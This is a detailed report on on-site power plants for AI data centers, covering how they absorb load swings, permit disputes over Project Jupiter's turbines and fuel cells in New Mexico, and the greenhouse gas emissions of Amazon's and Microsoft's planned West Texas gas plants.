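Suppose an isolated plant is running 2,000 MW of engines, whose moving parts hold enough energy to supply that output for one second. If the load jumps by 500 MW, the frequency starts falling by 7.5 Hz a second and is 1.5 Hz too low after a fifth of a second. If the Texas grid is running 60,000 MW of larger machines that store four seconds' worth of output, the same jump lowers the frequency by only about 0.06 Hz a second, 120 times more slowly.

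Small, fast swings in demand can damage generating equipment even when they barely change the electrical frequency. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis swung by 10–20 MW several times a second. Each change in load twists the shaft between a turbine and its generator. If the load swings at close to a frequency at which the shaft naturally twists back and forth, the twisting builds up and wears out the metal early. xAI responded by installing a first phase of 150 MW of Tesla batteries.

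One unnamed person told Malik that turbines at Colossus had cracked and that xAI added batteries to reduce the strain. Several others told him that crankshaft parts had broken off small gas engines at data centers. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not comment. Cracks can have other causes, but batteries are the remedy in both accounts of Colossus, and Holbrook and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism. The reports about engines are more worrying for Shackelford, which will have hundreds of engines.

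Connecting a data center to the grid passes some of the swings on to other customers and to other companies' generators. In 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued a rare top-level alert requiring large data centers to address the risk. Swings at data centers that stay off the grid don't affect grid customers.

### Batteries, flywheels and synchronous condensers

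Operators can put equipment between the computers and the generators to absorb swings in power demand. The main options differ in how long they can supply energy and how they behave during a short circuit.

| Equipment | How it works | How long it can help | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Electronics charge it when demand falls and discharge it when demand rises | Typically 2–4 hours at full output | Supplies little extra current in a short circuit |
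| Flywheel | A motor-generator stores energy in a heavy spinning wheel and takes it back out | 5–30 seconds | Cannot cover a long outage |
| Synchronous condenser | A generator spins like a motor with nothing attached, adding inertia and steadying the voltage | Seconds | Stores very little energy |

Batteries react quickly enough to follow the chips' power swings, and supplying 20 MW for 0.15 seconds uses less than one kilowatt-hour. But three swings a second add up to about 95 million a year. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, and others working with operators told Malik that some batteries installed to smooth demand had needed replacing within months or even weeks. The batteries may have been too small, or designed for occasional outages rather than constant use.

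Short circuits are also harder to detect in a plant with only batteries and other electronic sources. Normally, a short circuit causes a surge of current that trips a breaker and cuts off the faulty section. Engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their rated current, while the electronics in a battery system limit it to about 1.2 to 2 times. A conventional breaker may not respond to so small a surge. Synchronous condensers can supply the missing current because they are rotating machines.

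VoltaGrid usually pairs its engines with synchronous condensers, so Shackelford will probably have them. They would soften the first instant of a jump in demand, but the engines would have to follow any change lasting more than a few seconds. Batteries could handle some of those longer changes. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, another supplier of on-site power, has said its data center clients install batteries with, on average, about half the power capacity of their gas plants.

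AI developers can also smooth demand with software. Some run dummy calculations on their chips during pauses in training, which keeps power use steady but wastes electricity. At an off-grid site, this also burns more gas and adds running hours to the engines. Batteries are the better long-term solution if they last, but dummy calculations need no new equipment and can start immediately.

Load swings can also increase air pollution from turbines. Modern turbines keep NOx low by mixing gas with a lot of air before burning it, which keeps the flame relatively cool. That works only above about half of full output, or about 35% with upgrades. At lower output the thin mixture no longer burns steadily, so the controls add a richer, hotter flame that produces more NOx. Carbon monoxide and unburned fuel also increase. Operators therefore have to keep turbine output high while the computers' demand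 fluctuates.

Operators can keep turbines at full load by running fewer of them. At Goodnight, another Texas campus, the permit application calls for turbines to run at full load at all times, and operators will shut one down if the site needs less power, according to Cleanview. But a turbine at full load can't increase its output, and one that is off contributes no inertia. Batteries solve this by handling fast changes in demand while the turbines run steadily. This matters more for the turbines at Abilene and Memphis than for Shackelford, where operators can turn individual engines on and off in steps of less than 5 MW.

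### Buying power as a service

VoltaGrid is buying Shackelford's engines and selling the electricity, so Oracle does not buy the engines itself. This arrangement is called power as a service or energy as a service. The supplier works much like a utility with one customer. It finds the equipment, then builds, runs and maintains the plant. In return, it gets a long-term contract that sets out how much power it must deliver, from what date, how steady the voltage must be and how often the supply may fail.

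VoltaGrid began in 2020 by supplying power for remote mines and for the pumps used in oil and gas production, according to Power Magazine. Those jobs required generators that a crew could move quickly. xAI used 34 of VoltaGrid's truck-mounted units at Colossus 1. Such suppliers can also truck in compressed gas while a customer waits for a pipeline.

Money is the first obstacle for most projects. Lenders want a long contract with a creditworthy customer before they lend billions of dollars, and the customer wants a believable opening date before signing. But the developer can't give a date without ordering equipment, and equipment makers want deposits. Holbrook and colleagues describe three ways companies have solved this problem.

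xAI built its own plant and probably paid for it with shareholders' money. Other developers build the data center and the power plant together and charge a single price, which often exceeds $20 million per megawatt. Crusoe's $19.2 million per megawatt at Abilene is close to that. At some of Oracle's Stargate sites, the customer signs one contract for the buildings and another for the power.

Two contracts let each company do the work it knows, but Oracle could end up paying for a power plant with no data center to use it, or a data center with no power plant to run it. At Pandey and colleagues' prices for engines, 2.3 GW would cost about $3.9–4.6 billion. At 8% interest, leaving the whole plant idle for six months would cost about $160–180 million. VoltaGrid can limit that loss by installing engines as the buildings open.

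Unreliable power would cost much more than late buildings. A person who finances data centers told Malik that some were working only about 80% of the time, although investors had assumed they would run around the clock. If that happened at Shackelford, and computing there earned the $10–12 million per megawatt that Pandey and colleagues use for an AI cloud, the site would lose about $2.8–3.4 billion in revenue a year. The 80% figure comes from one unnamed source and is not limited to sites with gas plants. Still, it explains why a customer would pay extra for a supplier that guarantees its performance, though few suppliers could cover losses on that scale, which limits what the guarantee is worth.

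Some customers prefer to own the equipment. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators from a Texas company, OnePWR, for $3.4 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. That is $2,000 per kilowatt. An owner avoids paying a supplier's profit for ten years or more and can move the machines between sites, but has to find fuel, arrange maintenance and bear the cost of failures. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors about gas prices and pipeline limits.

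Joint ventures are another way to share the cost. In December 2026, the power company Vistra, the oil and gas producer Diamondback and Helix, which is backed by the investment firm KKR, announced a $2.3 billion venture near Midland, Texas. Focal News' *Vistra, Diamondback and KKR's Helix Plan $2.3B Gas-Fired AI Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that the campus will have up to 486 MW of gas generation, starting in late 2027. An unnamed AI lab had already signed for the first phase, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026), so the partners had the committed customer that lenders look for.

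### When the grid arrives

The Midland site could get a grid connection of up to 800 MW as early as 2029, one to two years after its gas plant opens. Its owners could then keep the plant as backup, sell its power to the grid, move the machines elsewhere or go on running them for the data center.

When developers call a plant a bridge, they usually mean that it will become the backup once the site connects to the grid. Colossus 1 has followed this path and now has a grid connection, Axios reported. A site can also keep its own plant as the main source of power and use the grid as the backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time on their own, and to cut their outages by a factor of ten once the grid connection arrives. For a site at 99.9%, that would reduce outages from nearly nine hours a year to less than one.

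Selling power to the grid makes sense mainly when prices are high. At the $4 gas price used for Socrates, fuel for Shackelford's engines would cost about $34 per MWh, and maintenance might add $12. The owner would sell whenever the market price was above about $46, if the grid connection allowed exports and the data center could spare the power.

Some plants are easier to move than others. VoltaGrid's engines come in containers, and turbines on trailers can leave in days, though the pipelines, foundations and air permit stay behind. Relocation is attractive now because new turbines are unavailable until after 2030. A glut would reduce what owners could earn from used generators elsewhere, probably just when many developers wanted to move theirs.

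Once the owner has paid for the engines, it is cheaper to keep running them than to buy power from the grid. Running them costs $46 per MWh, while industrial customers pay about $85 per MWh for grid power. For a steady load of 1 GW, the difference comes to about $340 million a year. Gas would have to rise to about $8.50 per million Btu before the grid became cheaper. The result is much the same for a customer under a service contract if it has to pay for the engines' capacity whether or not it uses them.

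This comparison overstates the savings from the gas plant because a site often pays for its grid connection even when it draws little power, as new data centers do under AEP Ohio's 85% minimum charge. If half of the $85 were fixed charges, a data center would save only about $42 per MWh by not drawing grid power, less than the $46 it would spend on running the engines. Whether the gas plant is a bridge or permanent may therefore depend more on how the utility sets its fees than on the price of gas.

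Abilene's turbines are more likely than Shackelford's engines to stay in reserve, because they burn more fuel and can supply only part of the campus. By contrast, a 2 GW Liberty Energy campus in West Texas is planned to start on its own power in late 2027 and could connect to the grid in 2028, but most of it would still be on a private network where on-site generation offsets what it draws from the grid.

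If the wait is five to seven years, a grid connection requested for Shackelford in 2025 would arrive between 2030 and 2032. Engines that start in 2027 would need their first major overhaul between about 2034 and 2037. Until then, Oracle would have good reason to keep using them because of the running costs, unless the grid's fixed charges were high. At the overhaul, VoltaGrid would have to spend heavily on the engines again, and Oracle could reasonably either pay for that or move to the grid.

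## Project Jupiter in New Mexico: permits, a pipeline and a change of technology

Oracle and OpenAI also plan to use Project Jupiter, a campus near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico. Its developers first proposed two gas turbine plants, each limited to just under the emissions level that triggers a stricter permit. The state objected, and thousands of people commented. In April 2026, the developers switched to about 2.46 GW of fuel cells, which would emit 92% less NOx. The campus still had no power in early November. The developers were waiting for an air permit, and the state's land commissioner had twice refused to let part of their gas pipeline run along state land.

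### How regulators decide which permit a plant needs

The permit a plant needs depends on its potential to emit, counted after any enforceable limits. Suppose a 250 MW plant emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour and runs all year:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g, or about 241 short tons

US permits use short tons of 2,000 pounds. With another 10 MW, the plant would emit 251 tons and could become a major source, which needs a stricter permit. The threshold for a major source depends on the type of plant and how clean the air already is.

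| Location and type of plant | NOx threshold (tons a year) | What a major source must do |
|---|---|---|
| Air meets federal standards, plant is of a listed type | 100 | Install the best available controls and model its effect on the air |
| Air meets federal standards, any other plant | 250 | The same |
| Air fails the ozone standard | 100, falling to 10 in the worst areas | Match the lowest emission rate that similar plants achieve and pay for cuts elsewhere |

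The listed types include large plants that burn fossil fuel to make steam for electricity, and EPA counts combined-cycle plants among them. Simple-cycle turbines, engines and fuel cells make no steam for a second turbine, so their threshold is 250 tons. The slightly perverse result is that a developer can avoid the stricter permit more easily with a less efficient turbine.

Limits are much tighter where the air is already poor. At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 25-ton threshold would allow only about 26 MW. A state rule can also require the stricter permit for a major source outside such an area, if the source would add more than a set amount of pollution at any place that already fails the standard for the same pollutant (New Mexico Environment Department, 2022).

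In 2018, EPA listed Sunland Park, a town a few miles from Project Jupiter, as failing the ozone standard. However, New Mexico relies on air monitors rather than making each applicant model its own effect on ozone. The monitors can only detect a problem once a plant is running.

A plant with high potential emissions can avoid the stricter permit by accepting limits on its hours, fuel or output. It is then called a "synthetic minor" source because only the limits keep it below the threshold. At the same emission rate, a 500 MW plant could emit 483 tons a year, but a permit that let it run for only half the year would reduce this to 241.

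This is legal and common. In one permit, EPA limited a proposed power plant to 8.35 tons of formaldehyde a year, below the 10-ton threshold for a single toxic pollutant. But inspectors must be able to check that a plant stays within its limits, which is harder if the limit is very close to the threshold.

### Two plants just under 250 tons

In November 2025, the company Acoma applied to build two plants for Project Jupiter, called the East and West Microgrids (a microgrid is a small private grid). The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* for the East plant lists nine large turbines, which total 2,393 MW. The department's notice for the West plant lists 54 smaller turbines, which total 1,677 MW. Although these smaller turbines were portable, Acoma applied for a permit instead of claiming the exemption that xAI used in Mississippi.

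Even with SCR to remove NOx, the East plant could have emitted up to 521 tons of it a year and the West plant up to 388. Acoma asked for caps of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. Acoma, LLC (2025) argued in its West application that the stricter federal review did not apply because the plant was not of a listed type and would emit less than 250 tons.

The state's air quality staff rejected both caps on December 17. In the New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025), they wrote that a limit less than a ton below the threshold was "not practically enforceable". The West plant's cap was 0.03 tons (60 pounds) below the threshold, an amount the plant would emit in about 40 minutes at its full potential emission rate.

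The staff also questioned a 10% reduction in the West plant's estimated emissions, which Acoma had made by assuming that the turbines would not always run at full output. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025) raises the same objection to reductions of 10% and 1% for the East plant's two configurations. The staff asked which pollution controls the plants would use, because the applications were inconsistent. In both letters, they pointed out that a second plant nearby would emit about the same amount.

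Acoma lowered both NOx caps to 245 tons, 2% below the major-source threshold. That margin is easier to enforce than the earlier one of 60 pounds, but the lower caps barely reduce the plants' combined pollution. In January 2026 the department accepted the applications as complete, classified each plant as a minor source, and said it intended to approve them by April 22.

The caps may have been realistic. Together they allowed 490 tons, or 54% of the 909 tons the plants could potentially emit. If emissions rise in proportion to output, the turbines could have averaged about 2.2 GW within the caps, fairly close to the 2.46 GW of fuel cells in the later plan. Much of the turbines' 4.07 GW would then have been spare capacity.

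But the caps set only a yearly total, with no specific limit on fuel or operating hours. In a public comment, Light argued that the state could not enforce such a cap and should use the plants' full potential emissions. This objection is fairly weak for NOx and carbon monoxide, because continuous monitors on every turbine would have measured both. It is stronger for fine particles, because the notice mentions no continuous monitor for them, though the proposal for the West plant also capped them at 245 tons.

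### Whether the two plants were one source

Opponents also argued that Acoma had split one power plant into two to avoid the stricter permit. Under federal rules, facilities count as one source only if they have a common owner or operator, belong to the same industrial group, and stand on adjoining or adjacent land.

Acoma was the applicant for both plants, and both would have powered the same campus. The only point really open to dispute was whether the sites were adjacent. Light put them less than a mile apart. Based on the state's notices, the plants' reference points appear to be about two miles apart, after correcting a misprint that places the West plant in Mexico. The sites are large, so their edges could be much closer.

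Acoma's best argument would have been that "adjacent" refers only to distance. In 2019, EPA told permitting agencies to judge adjacency by how close two facilities are, not by whether they work together. Under that reading, a shared customer would not be enough to treat the plants as one facility. The department's January notices treated the plants separately, although its December letters had raised their combined effect.

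Counted as one source, the plants would have exceeded the threshold even with both caps. Acoma would have had to apply for the stricter permit or keep the pair's emissions below 250 tons, about 27% of their combined potential emissions. It already planned to use SCR, so the stricter permit might not have changed the equipment much. The main drawback would have been a longer review, because the state has 180 days to decide on the stricter permit and 90 days for the simpler one.

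The state never had to settle the question, because Acoma withdrew the applications. In its draft analysis of the fuel cell plant, the New Mexico Environment Department considered the related question of whether the data center or any future facility nearby should count as part of the same source. A power plant and a data center normally belong to different industrial groups, but regulators can treat them as one source if one exists mainly to support the other.

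### The hearing and the redesign

The turbine applications drew about 7,155 public comments, both for and against. Most of the comments that staff had reviewed by late March included a request for a public hearing, according to *Request for Public Hearing Determination for Air Quality Permit Applications* (Hollenberg, 2026). Environment Secretary James Kenney agreed to hold one and moved the decision from April 22 to July 21. This extended the review from 90 days to 180, as long as the stricter permit would have taken.

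Oracle (2026) had defended the turbines in a letter to the state on March 2. It argued that actual emissions would be lower than the permit figures, which assumed continuous heavy use. It also offered to pay for at least 100 tons of permanent NOx cuts in New Mexico or the surrounding region, about a fifth of what the two caps allowed. It planned to add solar power, fuel cells or both by the end of 2029. Oracle described fuel cells as a source of "carbon-free energy", which is wrong if they run on natural gas.

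The developers soon replaced the turbines with fuel cells rather than using both. The New Mexico Environment Department received the new application on April 27 from Yucca Growth Infrastructure, a company with the same Austin address as Acoma, and accepted it as complete on May 27. The 180-day limit therefore ran out on November 23, four months after the deadline for the turbines.

The New Mexico Environment Department's draft *NSR Permit No. 10883* allows up to 2,275 clusters of Bloom Energy fuel cells, with a total capacity of 2,462 MW. In the next table, the fuel cell figures come mainly from a notice by the department, and the turbine figures are totals for the two plants. The greenhouse gas figure for the fuel cells comes from *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026). The one for the turbines is calculated from the 21% reduction in carbon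 dioxide that Oracle (2026) reported in a second letter, in July.

| Pollutant | Two turbine plants (tons a year) | Fuel cells (tons a year) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 490 | 37.2 | 92% |
| Carbon monoxide | 490 | 161.2 | 67% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 203.8 | 124.0 | 39% |
| Fine particles | 434.4 | 75.4 | 83% |
| Sulfur dioxide | 201.1 | 0.1 | Over 99% |
| Greenhouse gases | About 12.8 million | 10.1 million | 21% |

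### What fuel cells solve

Fuel cells emit very little NOx because they make electricity without burning the gas. At Project Jupiter they would emit about 0.0016 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, roughly one sixtieth of the rate in the 250 MW example. They also need no SCR, which can let ammonia escape into the air and help form fine particles. The turbine plants would have released up to 948 tons of ammonia a year, nearly twice their NOx emissions.

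The new plant would not need caps just below the 250-ton threshold. Its highest estimated total for a regulated local pollutant is 161.2 tons, for carbon monoxide. Emissions could be 55% higher than that before reaching the threshold, which leaves room for error in the estimates for a plant of unusual size. The plant would still need a federal operating permit, which is required from 100 tons and combines a plant's air pollution requirements in one document.

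A careful review has to look at pollutant concentrations as well as yearly tons, because lower yearly emissions do not guarantee cleaner air beside the plant. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that state staff noticed some estimated concentrations had doubled in new modeling of the fuel cells. A doubled concentration may still be within the legal limit. But the exhaust would come from 2,275 stacks, and if these are low, it could stay closer to the ground than exhaust from tall turbine stacks.

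### What they do not solve

Carbon dioxide would fall much less than NOx because the fuel cells still use natural gas. *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (Bowling, 2026) reported that the permit would allow more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces emit together. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, carbon dioxide alone cannot make a plant a major source, so a plant that emits 10 million tons of it a year can still count as minor. Oracle says the cells could later use hydrogen or biogas, but only once enough is available at a workable price.

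The 10.1 million tons may be an overestimate. It equals about 940 pounds per MWh if every cell runs at full output all year. A fuel cell with a heat rate of 6,000–7,000 Btu per kWh would emit about 700–820 pounds per MWh, which would put the plant's emissions at about 7.6–8.8 million tons a year at full output. The application probably includes a safety margin or allows for cells becoming less efficient with age.

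The plant's 2,462 MW of fuel cells would cost about $7.4–9.8 billion at the prices Pandey and colleagues gave for December 2025. The plant would have roughly 7,600 modules of 325 kW or 9,500 of 260 kW. If their main parts last five or six years, crews would eventually have to refurbish an average of about three to five modules a day.

Sudden changes in demand from AI training are another difficulty. Fuel cells have no heavy spinning parts to steady the frequency, and drawing current faster than fresh gas arrives can damage them. The plant would therefore need batteries or similar equipment to handle fast changes while the cells adjust slowly. Like batteries, the cells supply little extra current in a short circuit, so the plant might need synchronous condensers too.

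A large fuel cell plant may still work. Each cluster is small, and builders can test the first ones before installing the rest. But in an isolated plant of this size, all the clusters, batteries and controls must work together, and builders can't confirm that by testing a few cells.

### Fuel cells in Ohio and a smaller site in New Jersey

Amazon's smaller project in Hilliard, Ohio, uses the same fuel cell technology. Ohio's environmental agency approved 228 Bloom fuel cells for the project in 2025, with a combined capacity of 73 MW. At Project Jupiter's emission rate, they would release about one ton of NOx a year. The city still appealed the permit, partly because of the fuel cells' carbon dioxide emissions. Project Jupiter's plant would be about 34 times larger, so Hilliard offers little evidence about whether a 2.46 GW plant would be stable.

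NOx limits are tighter in New Jersey, where Nebius is building 300 MW of computing for Microsoft, than in most of New Mexico. A plant in New Jersey becomes a major source at 25 tons of NOx a year. A 300 MW plant that emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour would emit about 290 tons a year, while fuel cells at Project Jupiter's rate would emit less than five. This makes fuel cells attractive in places with poor air quality, even if they cost twice as much as turbines.

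Thomas has reported permit and pipeline delays at sites in New Jersey as well as New Mexico. The Nebius contract gives an idea of what such delays can cost, since its $17.4 billion, spread evenly over five years, comes to $290 million a month. Fuel cells can shorten a dispute over NOx, but a data center that relies on them cannot earn revenue until it has gas.

### The pipeline and the missed deadline

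At full output, Project Jupiter's fuel cells would need roughly 340–400 million cubic feet of gas a day. Supplying that much by road would take more than 400 tanker loads of liquefied gas daily, so the site needs a pipeline. *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (Prokop, 2026) describes a proposed 17-mile line that would cost $60 million, less than 1% of the likely cost of the fuel cells it would supply.

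The Green Chile pipeline was to run partly along state land. In July 2026 the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the developer's second request to build there, citing climate change. The developer could move the route off state land, but it would then need other landowners' agreement and possibly new approvals.

The pipeline and the fuel cells also depended on each other, and neither could start if regulators made each wait for the other. Prokop reported in March that the pipeline could go ahead only if the state approved the air permits, which were then for turbines. In August the environmental group New Energy Economy asked the hearing officer, Max Shepherd, to throw out the fuel cell application because the pipeline had no legal authorization.

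New Energy Economy reasonably argued that a long hearing would waste the public's time if the plant could never get gas. But an air permit only allows emissions and does not guarantee a fuel supply. Developers often seek several approvals at once and accept the risk that one will fail. Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter hearing officer reverses course on air quality permit application* reports that Shepherd first ordered the developer to explain where the gas would come from, then left the question for the hearing.

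The hearing date was just as contentious. Shepherd had set it for October 19, and on July 27 he said he would keep that date. Oracle met the governor the same day. Two days later, Shepherd moved the hearing up to September 14, after the developer argued that October would leave the state too little time to decide by November 23. Opponents saw political pressure, but the timing alone does not prove it, and the deadline the developer cited was real.

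On August 23 the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the hearing while it considered New Energy Economy's claim that the hearing was premature. Shepherd stepped down the next day, after other opponents had accused him of running an unfair process (Bowling, 2026, *Contested New Mexico hearing officer for Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing*).

Yucca asked the court to let the lawyers at least exchange written filings during the stay, warning that the November deadline could otherwise become "impossible to meet". The justices refused on September 1 without giving reasons (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On September 17 they unanimously lifted the stay and denied an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). KSFR reported that the court rejected two challenges in all (2026, *New Mexico Supreme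 Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

The developers won in court but lost more than three weeks. A new hearing officer then set the hearing for December 7 (Bowling, 2026, *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*). The state had to decide on the permit by November 23, so it could not meet the deadline and hear the evidence first. Searchlight New Mexico reported in *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) that by the end of October, neither the department nor the hearing officer had been willing to rule officially on the conflict.

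Yucca's lawyer had told the July scheduling meeting that the company would lose $325 million a month from November, Source NM reported. That would be about $1.6 million a year per megawatt of fuel cells, far below the $10–12 million a year that a cloud company earns from each megawatt of computing. Yucca may have been counting mainly rent from Oracle, the tenant, which could explain the difference. Oracle and OpenAI could lose much more if they have chips ready and nowhere else to run them.

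Oracle accuses opponents of "deliberately foot-dragging" over an application that it says meets all air quality requirements. It expects the project to create about 4,000 construction jobs and support 1,500 continuing ones, and it has promised to pay all the project's energy costs. County officials backed $165 billion in bonds for the campus. Opponents reply that the developers created their own emergency by putting up buildings before they had a permit or a gas supply. Some want more than a delay, including Cimino, who asked the state in *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application* to deny the permit or require much more environmental review.

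The state's position has been less consistent. Its staff stopped Acoma from setting caps almost exactly at the threshold, then proposed to approve slightly lower ones. They also made a preliminary finding that the fuel cells would meet air quality standards, before the hearing and the later questions about modeled concentrations. Such findings are normal, but this one gave opponents another reason to doubt that the hearing would matter.

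By November 5 the developers had joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing, their first request for a delay (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). They would not have asked lightly, since they expect to lose $325 million a month. The missing pipeline may have made the delay easier to accept, because even an approved plant could not run without gas. A new land commissioner takes office in January 2027 and could reconsider the pipeline's route.

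## Amazon and Microsoft in West Texas: the largest plants and their carbon emissions

Amazon and Microsoft have each chosen a site in the West Texas oilfields for a data center campus with its own gas plant. Amazon's plant, GW Ranch, could have up to 7.65 GW of turbines, more than any gas plant now running in the United States. Chevron plans a roughly 2.7 GW plant for Microsoft about 30 miles to the west. The developers first asked Texas for permission to emit a combined 45 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The plants would probably emit about 30% less because some of their machines are spares.

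Building every gas plant proposed for US data centers would increase the country's power sector carbon dioxide emissions by about 20%, while building a quarter of the capacity would increase them by about 5%. The net increase depends on which power plants would otherwise have supplied the data centers through the grid.

### Amazon's plant in Pecos County

Pacifico Energy is developing GW Ranch, the plant that AFP described in August 2026 as a 7.5 GW project for Amazon, on more than 8,000 acres north of Fort Stockton. Texas issued its air permit in January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the ‘Largest Power Project’*. GW Ranch may not stay the largest for long, since Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers* mentions a 9.2 GW plant planned in Ohio.

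Global Energy Monitor's *GW Ranch Energy Center* lists 1,312.5 MW of mid-sized Siemens Energy turbines and 6,342 MW of other turbines, with no combined-cycle units. The Siemens total divides exactly into 21 turbines of 62.5 MW. If there are 21, the other 14 turbines average about 453 MW each, roughly the size of the largest gas turbines. The site's nameplate capacity is 53% higher than the permit's nominal output of 5 GW, the same margin as at Meta's Socrates South. The failure of one of the larger turbines would remove 9% of the site's supply.

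Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported that Pacifico promised first power in the first half of 2027. *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, a page by the campaign group Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon, gives the schedule as about 1 GW in 2027, growing toward 5 GW by 2031. The 2027 date looks hard to meet, because crews were still clearing land in late July 2026 and the first phase of Socrates took about a year to build with much smaller machines.

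Gabriel Collins, an energy researcher at Rice University, told Inside Climate News that projects like this open in steps of perhaps 100 MW and may never reach full size. He calculated that at 7.65 GW the plant would burn 1–2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 4–7% of the Permian Basin's gas output in 2025.

Pacifico also plans up to 750 MW of solar panels and 1.8 GW of batteries at the site, according to Thomas. Amazon spokesperson Margaret Callahan said only that the company was "exploring opportunities" for both, in a statement quoted in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (Webb, 2026). The batteries would not generate electricity, and even the full 750 MW of solar would make little difference to emissions. If the panels averaged 28% of their capacity, they would supply about 4% of a steady 5 GW load.

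Amazon says the campus is "designed to transition to grid-connected service" but has given no date for the connection. Pacifico's permit application describes a plant that will be neither connected to the local grid nor able to sell power to it, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits. The two descriptions could both be accurate if the campus starts off the grid and connects later.

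Pacifico met with officials in neighboring Brewster County in September 2026 about a similar project, according to Cantrell (2026), in *Developer behind Amazon's Pecos County data center approaches Brewster County officials*.

### Chevron's plant for Microsoft

On June 22, 2026, Chevron (2026) announced a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft with power from a plant called Kilby, near Pecos in Reeves County. Chevron is an oil company and has never built a large power plant for a data center. It has worked on the project with the investment firm Engine No. 1.

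Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) describes a campus of about 2 GW, which the company will build over five to seven years. The gas plant will initially run separately from the public grid, and Microsoft expects to connect both the plant and the data center to the grid later. The announcement includes no on-site solar panels or batteries.

Kilby has a more varied set of machines than GW Ranch. Global Energy Monitor's *Kilby power plant* lists:

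| Machines | Capacity | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 small turbines (Solar Turbines) | 373 MW | 2027 |
| 29 smaller turbines (Solar Turbines) | 393 MW | 2028 |
| Two combined-cycle units | 1,111 MW | 2028 |
| Three large simple-cycle turbines (GE Vernova) | 990 MW | 2029 |

The total is 2,868 MW, a little more than the 2.67 GW Chevron announced. Chevron has also considered adding another 2.5 GW. The combined-cycle units should make Kilby cleaner than a plant with only simple-cycle turbines, but some of the small turbines are due a year earlier.

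Kilby is less advanced than GW Ranch. Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026) reports that Chevron had not started construction in June. The company expected to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026 and start supplying power in 2028. The state was still considering the air permit in June, when it scheduled the public meeting announced in TCEQ's *Energy Forge One LLC* (2026).

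### How the customers became known

Both plants appeared in public records months before anyone could connect them to a technology company. Pacifico GW LLC and Energy Forge One LLC, a Chevron subsidiary, filed the applications, and the application summaries do not list a customer.

Pacifico applied for GW Ranch's air permit in August 2025. A year later, Cleanview linked the project to Amazon using Amazon's construction permits and a satellite image.

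Kilby's customer became known through business announcements. Lanin's *What Microsoft and Chevron Left Out of the Pecos Headlines* traces the project from January 2025, when Chevron and Engine No. 1 announced a partnership to build up to 4 GW for data centers. Energy Forge One applied for an air permit in October, and Chevron named West Texas as the location in November. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to negotiate exclusively with Chevron. Blum (2026), in *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal*, described the deal as potentially the largest yet between a US oil company and a big technology company.

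Lanin argues that investors who read the right filings can see such projects coming. The filings did reveal the power plants, but they did not reliably show who would use them. Texas issued the permit for GW Ranch before Amazon's role became public, so nobody could have raised the company's climate pledge during the review. Doing so might not have changed the result, since an air permit depends on the plant's emissions and controls, regardless of who buys the power.

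### What the two plants would emit

Pacifico applied to emit 33.2 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming). Kilby's original application was for 11.6 million tons, according to TCEQ. Together these come to 44.8 million tons, which matches the "45 million metric tons" that Day and Chediak reported from regulatory filings.

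But the permit figures are in short tons, which are about 9% lighter than metric tons, so the correct total is about 41 million metric tons. Kilby's plans have also grown since the original application, which listed 2,595 MW. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Environmental Integrity Project, lists the plant at 2,869 MW and 13.9 million short tons, which would bring the total for the two plants to about 43 million metric tons. Kilby's capacity rose by about 11% and its emissions by 20%, so the added machines are probably less efficient than the rest.

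These totals are upper limits for plants running flat out all year. A better estimate starts from the emissions per megawatt-hour that the permit figures imply, and applies them to the load that each plant will actually serve. For GW Ranch:

33.2 million short tons ÷ (7,650 MW × 8,760 hours) = 0.495 short tons per MWh

5,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.495 = 21.7 million short tons

The next table gives the same calculation for both plants. It assumes that Microsoft's campus draws a steady 2 GW.

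| | GW Ranch | Kilby |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 7,650 MW | 2,869 MW |
| Maximum emissions (short tons a year) | 33.2 million | 13.9 million |
| Emissions per MWh (short tons) | 0.495 | 0.553 |
| Load | 5,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Emissions at that load (short tons a year) | 21.7 million | 9.7 million |
| The same in metric tons | 19.7 million | 8.8 million |

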